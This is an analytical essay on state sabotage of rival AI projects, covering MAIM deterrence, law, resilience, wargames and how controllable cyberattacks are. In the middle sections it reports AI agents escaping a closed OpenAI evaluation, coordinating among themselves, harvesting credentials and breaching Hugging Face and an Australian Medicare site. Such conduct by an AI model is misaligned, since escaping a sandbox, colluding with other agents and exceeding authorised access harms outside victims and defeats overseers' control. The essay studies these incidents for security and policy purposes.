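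Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that it lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming, knows who launched it, and will almost certainly do terrible damage in return with its surviving weapons. AI progress happens in small steps, a state can hide some of it, and nobody knows whether an attack on an AI project would succeed.

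Hendrycks and Khoja think this applies the wrong standard. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to disable a project before the project becomes dangerous. They compare this with American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. Their reply addresses the worry about whether a state could still retaliate after being attacked, but not the worries about visibility and success, because a state acting in advance must see the project in time and be able to stop it. Iran is also an awkward comparison, since years of sabotage there ended in air strikes on a country that could not respond with nuclear weapons.

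The two sides also use nearly the same evidence for opposite purposes. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear policy review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think this threat could deter China from sabotaging American AI. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar statements by American generals to show that a threat can work without a precise red line. They point out that no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. But if vague threats have protected the grid, they may also protect the data centres that depend on it. Saboteurs would then have to use methods too quiet to provoke retaliation, which are also the least able to coerce.

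Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to accepting MAIM: the United States could promise massive retaliation for sabotage, harden its projects and conceal their progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The strategy would deter an announced attack on a data centre much better than it would deter sabotage that looked like a bug, because Washington could not punish an attack it had not noticed.

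The critics also doubt that anyone can draw a usable red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at fully automated AI research, which they say would take months or years to produce superintelligence under most projections, leaving time to respond. Abecassis thinks it could move too fast for that. He also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with each state's own spying and develop into inspections later. This is only a partial answer, because a state that sabotages a project would often lose the hidden access it uses to watch that project.

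Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can see these activities more easily, but states would have to forgo some of the benefits of advanced AI.

After reading this exchange, Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or other attacks, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that China causes such a delay and the United States backs down. The first two alone imply a 42% chance of the delay, whether or not the United States backs down. These are one researcher's guesses, and he rightly notes that the steps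 affect each other, since China would be less willing to attack if it expected a fierce response.

Delaney considers cyberattacks the most likely method because states already use them routinely, whereas missile strikes on a rival's AI companies would break with all normal practice. *Against racing to AGI* warns that this option may not last, because a well-funded project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its own software flaws, and might become resistant even to a major power's hackers. If other covert methods also stopped working, deterrence would depend on missiles. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there.

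One way to avoid this is to leave AI projects somewhat vulnerable. Delaney lists this among the policies that supporters of MAIM might favour, and Hendrycks and Khoja also advise against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But criminals and other states could exploit the same weaknesses. It would also be odd for a government to tell its most valuable companies not to protect themselves too well, and the companies might refuse.

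*Against racing to AGI* also argues that MAIM could only be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers train powerful models without huge data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer that paper by name, but they seem to accept the point. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can set up a system of inspections.

### A legal reason to avoid making demands

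International law may also discourage states from combining sabotage with coercion. The legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen concluded that it would not always forbid the United States from corrupting the data that China uses to develop AI, though they were not advocating this. Their analysis appeared in the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a 2024 series from the Lieber Institute, the US Military Academy's centre for the law of war.

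Corn and Jensen reasoned that corrupting data would probably not count as a use of force, which the UN Charter prohibits with few exceptions. It might still break the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. That rule covers coercive acts that concern matters a state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen gave the most weight to the intended outcome, so the operation could be unlawful if the United States corrupted the data to dictate what China did or to deprive it of a protected right.

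A government that quietly slows its rival's project therefore has a better legal position than one that damages it and demands a halt. The difference is not completely clear, because a state might argue that it has a protected right to choose its own technology policy and that even silent sabotage takes that choice away. Very little state practice exists to settle the matter.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Corn and Jensen, however, thought China's AI development extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack. But they were considering the AI research of the time. A government that believed its rival was weeks from building a decisive weapon would probably argue differently, and it might also pay little attention to the law.

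### Making sabotage matter less

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), analysts at RAND, would give up threats of sabotage and concentrate on surviving it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published in April, recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter the new military capabilities that AI may give its rivals. The strategy is meant to help the country avoid disaster however the race to AGI goes, not to win the race or slow it down. It draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

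In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND analysts who had criticised MAIM in 2025, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. The Cold War stayed cold because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. Above all, he proposes that they disperse, protect and duplicate what they cannot do without.

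Resilience would weaken both uses of sabotage, since a developer with good backups loses less time to a hidden attack and has less reason to fear an announced one. A promise not to attack would be harder to rely on, because neither government could be sure that the other had kept its word when a training run failed.

Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secretive and heavily protected race would cause panic. Whether resilience or threats are safer depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence might arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single advance lets one country dominate the rest. If so, a state that is slightly behind can wait, and resilience looks much safer than threats. But if recursive self-improvement could produce a decisive lead within months, the same backups and defences would protect the project that everyone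 else had reason to fear.

Mazarr thinks there will be no sudden leap, but he accepts that governments might come to believe in one. He thinks neither the American nor the Chinese government does at present. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, with the wide use of AI mattering as much as the most advanced models.

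### What officials might do

RAND has tried to find out how American officials would respond to crises over advanced AI. In its *Infinite Potential* exercises, which include a scenario called Cyber Surprise, participants play the president's senior national security advisers for about two hours. Rich Girven of RAND describes the exercises as practice for such crises, not predictions.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, AI agents that had escaped human control launched a worldwide cyberattack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that participants badly needed to know who was responsible, because the responses suited to different culprits were incompatible. They might want to threaten a foreign government if they suspected it, but might need its help if the AI was acting alone. Sabotage of an AI laboratory could cause the same confusion. The laboratory's leaders would have to consider a bug,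 a foreign attack and misbehaviour by the model, and a well-hidden saboteur could not count on them to conclude that they had been attacked.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in another scenario, Two Moonshots, participants who saw an advantage in being first wanted a more aggressive response. A threat to delay an AI project would therefore meet the most resistance from the officials who cared most about the delay.

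Abecassis has seen a similar pattern in war games about superintelligence. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both projects without stopping them. He had not yet seen hacking, spying or even military strikes halt AI development in a game, though he stresses that this is a small sample. Players also know that no real city will suffer if they carry on.

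Game theory gives one reason to expect this. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the rivalry between the United States and China. In the model, if the two countries choose only once, both choose sabotage, because it keeps a country from falling behind a rival that does the same and lets it gain ground on one that does not. Root then adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as loss of control over AI, and finds that these could make cooperation possible.

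In repeated contests, rivals can sometimes deter cheating by punishing it in the next round. Hidden sabotage undermines this, because a state cannot punish sabotage it has not noticed and may punish its rival for an accident. Two governments that would both prefer a truce might therefore return to sabotage after a series of accidental failures.

CNAS wants Washington to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and that exercise could test some of this. CNAS distinguishes between the period when both countries are pursuing AGI, the point when one is about to reach it, and the time after one has it. Officials might prefer quiet delay in the early period and an open ultimatum when AGI is close. It would be useful to make them decide, in each case, whether to tell Beijing what they had done.

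### The public record

Nobody seems to have shown publicly that a state has sabotaged a rival's frontier AI project, meaning one building the most advanced models. In April 2025, Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, there were no visible threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Ukraine's drones hit Yandex's supercomputers in October 2026, but that was open retaliation in an existing war, and Russia is not among the leaders in AI.

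Governments may have held back because they fear retaliation or, as Mazarr suggests, because they do not think a decisive moment is near. They may still be preparing. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services and cyber commands spy on important foreign technology and get ready to disrupt it even when the stakes are low.

Someone may also have already sabotaged an AI project without getting caught. Researchers took about two decades to work out what fast16 had been doing. If you had thought there was a 30% chance that a state had secretly sabotaged a frontier project, and a 20% chance that such an operation would have become public by now, the lack of a public case should lower your estimate only to about 26%. If the sabotage had come with an open demand, the chance of it becoming public would probably have been 90%, and your estimate should fall to about 4%.

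## When the effects of a cyberattack escape the attacker's control

Brinkmanship needs a danger that neither government can fully control, and cyberattacks sometimes create one. Code can spread to computers the attacker never meant to reach, and in 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' systems without anyone ordering them to. But a government can use such a danger to coerce a rival only if the rival can do something to end it.

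### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that hackers usually have to give up some control over an attack to make it faster or more damaging. He regards hacking as a form of subversion, like planting a spy in an institution to turn it against its owners. The attacker works through a system that somebody else designed, understands it only partly, and loses access if the owner notices.

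Maschmeyer thinks an attacker can maximise at most two of speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from starting an operation to causing an effect. Intensity combines the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control means control over both the hacked system and what happens as a result. Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. Hackers who try to reach more computers are more likely to be noticed. To limit the damage, they have to prepare for longer and usually settle for fewer targets.

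He tested the idea on five operations against Ukraine, which he attributes to Russian military intelligence.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Problem for the hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 months | Computers disrupted for several hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, western Ukraine, 2015 | 19 months | Six-hour blackout | Staff switched to manual control |
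| Power grid, Kyiv, 2016 | 31 months | Blackout of 75 minutes | Malware sent commands to the wrong addresses |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets affected | It did too little damage to matter |

The evidence fits the theory only loosely. The Kyiv operation took the longest to prepare but caused the shortest blackout, although its malware could in principle have damaged equipment. Maschmeyer presents BadRabbit as a more careful successor to NotPetya, but by his own dates, work on BadRabbit began three months before work on NotPetya, so its longer preparation may have had little to do with caution. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, also thought that Maschmeyer overlooked several key factors when he judged cyber operations to be of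 limited use.

*The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) argues that cyber operations become less effective, and so less attractive, as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. A government trying to stop a rival that seemed weeks from superintelligence would want a fast and severe attack, which by Maschmeyer's reasoning is the kind it could control least. It might well decide that such an attack was too unreliable, but it might also go ahead if the only alternatives were missiles or defeat.

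Poor control more often weakens an attack than makes it dangerous. In the first three Ukrainian cases, the hackers lost control because staff restored the systems or the malware did not work properly. Only NotPetya seems to have gone much further than its creators wanted.

### NotPetya and Stuxnet

Sandworm, the hacking group behind NotPetya, broke into Intellect Services, a Ukrainian company that makes a popular accounting program called M.E.Doc. The company had not updated at least one of its servers for years. The hackers hid their malware in a routine M.E.Doc update in June 2017 and activated it five days later. The malware spread by itself from each infected computer to others on the same network and scrambled their data. Victims saw a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the data because no key existed to unscramble it.

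Maschmeyer reports that NotPetya cut Ukraine's economic output in 2017 by about 0.5%. The malware also reached companies around the world, including Russia's state oil company, Rosneft, and this spread accounts for much of the estimated $10 billion in damage. Forensic analysis suggests that Sandworm underestimated how far the malware would spread. Some analysts instead read NotPetya as a warning to foreign companies not to do business in Ukraine. If they are right, the damage abroad was less accidental than Maschmeyer thinks.

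No country responded with military force. The United States, Britain and Australia joined Ukraine in condemning Russia. The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018, almost nine months after the attack, and charged six Russian intelligence officers in 2020. Ukraine kept pursuing closer ties with the European Union, so Russia achieved little beyond the economic harm.

This is good evidence that even a very costly runaway attack need not lead to war. But governments had months to work out what had happened, and the United States and Russia were not in an acute military crisis.

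Stuxnet spread to computers outside Natanz but did little harm elsewhere, because its destructive instructions targeted the equipment at Natanz. The danger from runaway code therefore depends on both how far it spreads and what it does to computers it wasn't meant to reach.

Sabotage of an AI project could resemble Stuxnet if the code looked for one laboratory's training run and altered only that run, or NotPetya if it wiped every disk it could reach. An attacker might also tamper with software that many AI developers use to train models, and so spoil work in allied countries or its own laboratories.

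Even a carefully designed cyberattack can harm the attacker's own country. Sandworm made BadRabbit's damage reversible and had it spread only when someone clicked on a fake software update, but about 65% of its victims were in Russia.

### AI agents at Hugging Face

An AI agent can choose new targets and methods as it operates, whereas a computer worm follows instructions that a person wrote, even if the results surprise that person. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to.

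OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well its models could hack. In a test called ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents worked on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards to find out the most its models could do.

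Agents that were stuck on their tasks began leaving each other messages in Artifactory. They also used flaws in it to reach the internet, where some looked for the answers and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, and others used zero-days to run commands on the company's servers. On 12 July, four days after setting up the message board they used for this attack, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers and had collected passwords and other credentials from four regions.

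The agents divided up the work and passed on instructions. One agent paused because attacking a real company seemed unauthorised, then carried on after another posted "GO". Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it had come from. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security system did not issue an alert until 19 July, after detecting unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials. The company linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and admitted its part on 21 July.

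OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using an earlier message board and the internet. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage, but the managers who dealt with it did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Their team fixed some of the flaws, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It then locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some training and isolated its test systems more thoroughly. It also began to require automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In late August, the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of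 training by reward, was still on hold.

ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta, two other leading AI developers, had also disclosed autonomous hacks by their models. In those cases, the developer had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had escaped a closed test.

The Hugging Face attack fits Maschmeyer's trilemma, since it was fast and wide-ranging and no person controlled it. But AI may also make the trilemma less strict. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it normally uses with ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this test. A government would find it harder to limit its own sabotage agents, because it would want them to break into a rival's infrastructure but leave everyone else's alone, even when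 they got stuck.

Sulmeyer expects AI mainly to make up for a shortage of skilled hackers. The July incident suggests that AI could also make hacking less predictable, especially if a government cannot supervise thousands of agents as closely as it would a small team of people.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In another incident, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that published statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) dates the breach to June, while AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives the date as 18 July and says that the site held only aggregate spending data. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information, according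 to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

The government was angry all the same, partly because OpenAI did not reveal the breach until September. Albanese called the breach unacceptable, described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that three other government systems might also have been affected.

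Australia treated the breach as a matter for regulators and perhaps the police. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes possible law enforcement action and new laws from 2027. In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and compulsory reporting of such breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that there would be "significant penalties".

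Australian officials could respond in this way because an American company had admitted responsibility and the United States is a close ally. Even so, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found delays and worry in the government's emails and text messages. A much less friendly government might not have believed the company.

### If the victim had been a rival

Neither break-in was an attack by a state. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. His belief was reasonable because the two companies were investigating the incident together and OpenAI had little to gain from attacking Hugging Face.

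If the agents had instead entered a Chinese AI laboratory during a crisis over Taiwan, investigators would have found stolen credentials, previously unknown software flaws and an intruder in control of many servers. These are signs of a capable intelligence service, and the investigators could hardly have guessed that the intruder was looking for the answers to a test. If they had traced the activity to American computers, the US government would have honestly denied responsibility, but its denial would not have been convincing.

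An admission several days later might not have helped much, because a government caught preparing sabotage would also have reason to blame a runaway test. Any later saboteur could also cite the July incident to make that excuse more plausible. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its models' behaviour independently. Beijing would probably have wanted its own experts to see the records, but these would have revealed a lot about an unreleased American model's capabilities and its unfixed flaws.

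The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September seems well suited to such an accident, but a government can't report an accident until it knows about it, and by then the victim might already have retaliated. OpenAI's alarm came 11 days after its agents got back onto the internet, and Australia did not learn of the Medicare breach for months.

Deliberate attacks by AI agents can also be hard to trace. In *Dark models*, Kang Lee (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than those using models from OpenAI or Anthropic, because the Chinese companies do not report criminal use of their products. Lee describes an intrusion in Taiwan in early July 2026. Over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than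 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Dream, the Israeli security company that investigated, could not tell which model the hackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not say who was behind it.

Lee contrasts this with a scanning system that Chinese contractors had built for themselves. The US Justice Department seized the system's internet addresses in August. But the contractors had been operating since 2018, so AI is not the only thing that makes hackers difficult to stop. Identifying the model would not necessarily identify the attacker either, since anyone can download an open model and run it privately.

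Poor attribution could make escalation less likely or more likely. A government that does not know who attacked it has nobody to retaliate against, and in quiet times it will probably investigate and wait. Lee found that people in Taiwan were remarkably calm about the millions of daily intrusion attempts on government networks. During a crisis, leaders may be less willing to wait and may blame the rival they already fear.

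### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise gave participants an extreme version of this problem. RAND ran it four times in 2025 and published the results that October. About a third of the 50 participants were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. At first, nobody told the participants who was responsible.

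RAND reports that participants considered the attack an act of war if China was responsible, and wanted a forceful response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants thought they might need a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting alone, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

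Even though the participants were uncertain, the possibility of more attacks pushed them towards aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They wanted better ways to tell who had launched an AI agent and whether an attack was accidental.

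A week later in the scenario, the four groups learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. All four then considered cooperation with China essential and said a private channel set up beforehand would help. But a real government could not count on a clear answer within a week, and if it had already sent forces towards Taiwan, cooperation would be much harder to arrange. The exercise could not show how Beijing would have behaved in the meantime.

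### Danger that a rival can end

Accidents like these could frighten governments, but brinkmanship also requires the rival to know about the risk and to be able to end it by yielding.

| | What would the rival know? | Would the danger end if it yielded? |
|---|---|---|
| Malware like NotPetya | It would see the damage but might not know what the attacker wanted | No, because the code would keep spreading and the lost data would not come back |
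| A runaway AI agent | Possibly nothing for weeks, and then not whether anyone had sent it | No, because no government would be directing it |
| Damage to shared cloud services | It would see the failure, and would know the demand if the attacker announced one | Only if the attacker could stop the damage and nobody else repaired it first |

NotPetya clearly fails the test. Russia disguised the attack with a fake ransom demand and didn't tell Ukraine how to make it stop. Maschmeyer points out that analysts have offered several plausible interpretations of its message, which suggests that any signal was unclear. Even a clear demand would have come too late for the computers NotPetya had already wiped. Russia could have used the attack to make a later threat more believable, but only by coming closer to admitting responsibility.

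A runaway agent is an even worse instrument, because its target has nobody to yield to. Fear of it might still change how governments behave, as when participants in RAND's exercise turned to China for help. But they would be cooperating against a common danger, and neither side would have won a concession.

A government could order an agent to stop its attack once the rival halted a training run. The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to doubt that this would work. Most of the agents already had the correct answer to their task, but many kept attacking for days because they had wrongly concluded from material online that the answer would not be enough. An agent told to attack until it had proof that a secret project had stopped could make a similar mistake, and the rival would have no reliable way to correct it.

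A stop command might not be dependable either. OpenAI's agents did not always distrust instructions from other agents, so the target of a real attack might be able to forge the command and end the attack without conceding. An attacker that made its agents ignore unfamiliar commands might have trouble stopping them itself.

An attack on shared cloud services has the best chance of working as coercion, since both countries would suffer and everyone would notice. Suppose an attacker disabled a service that its own banks and a rival's AI laboratory both used, then demanded that the laboratory stop training. The cloud company would start repairs at once. The rival could wait if the company was likely to restore the service within two days, and it would gain nothing by yielding if nobody could restore it. The attacker would therefore need to cause damage that only it could undo. That requires a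 lot of control, but the attack is supposed to be frightening because it is uncontrolled.

Companies and governments in other countries could retaliate against the attacker, or press it to stop before the rival had conceded anything. They could not, however, halt the rival's training run.

A campaign of risky attacks might work better than a single one, because the rival could end the campaign by yielding. An attacker may be unable to recall self-spreading code after releasing it, but it can still choose not to release more. Suppose it launches one such attack every month until the rival stops a training run, and each attack carries a 2% chance of a disaster for both countries. If the run has ten months left, the rival faces a total risk of about 18% by continuing. If it stops the run after two attacks, it has faced a risk of about 4% and avoids a further risk of about 15%.

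Sandworm could hardly have carried out monthly attacks in 2017, when NotPetya took six months to prepare. AI could make a faster campaign possible, since OpenAI's agents found and used several zero-days within a week. But the attacker would have to claim responsibility each month and would expose itself to the same risk of disaster. The rival would also have to believe that code or agents from earlier attacks would not cause a disaster after the rival gave in. The more independently the agents acted, the harder that would be to believe.

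Fear of losing control may restrain the attacker more than it coerces the rival. According to a Lawfare review of his later book, Maschmeyer thinks cyber operations sometimes carry a greater risk of escalation than older methods of subversion. A government that agreed might prefer to bribe an engineer, or to test its code for another six months. The controls that Sandworm built into BadRabbit, released four months after NotPetya, suggest that even a reckless group can become more careful. But caution takes time, and a government might think it had too little if it believed its rival was about to achieve superintelligence.
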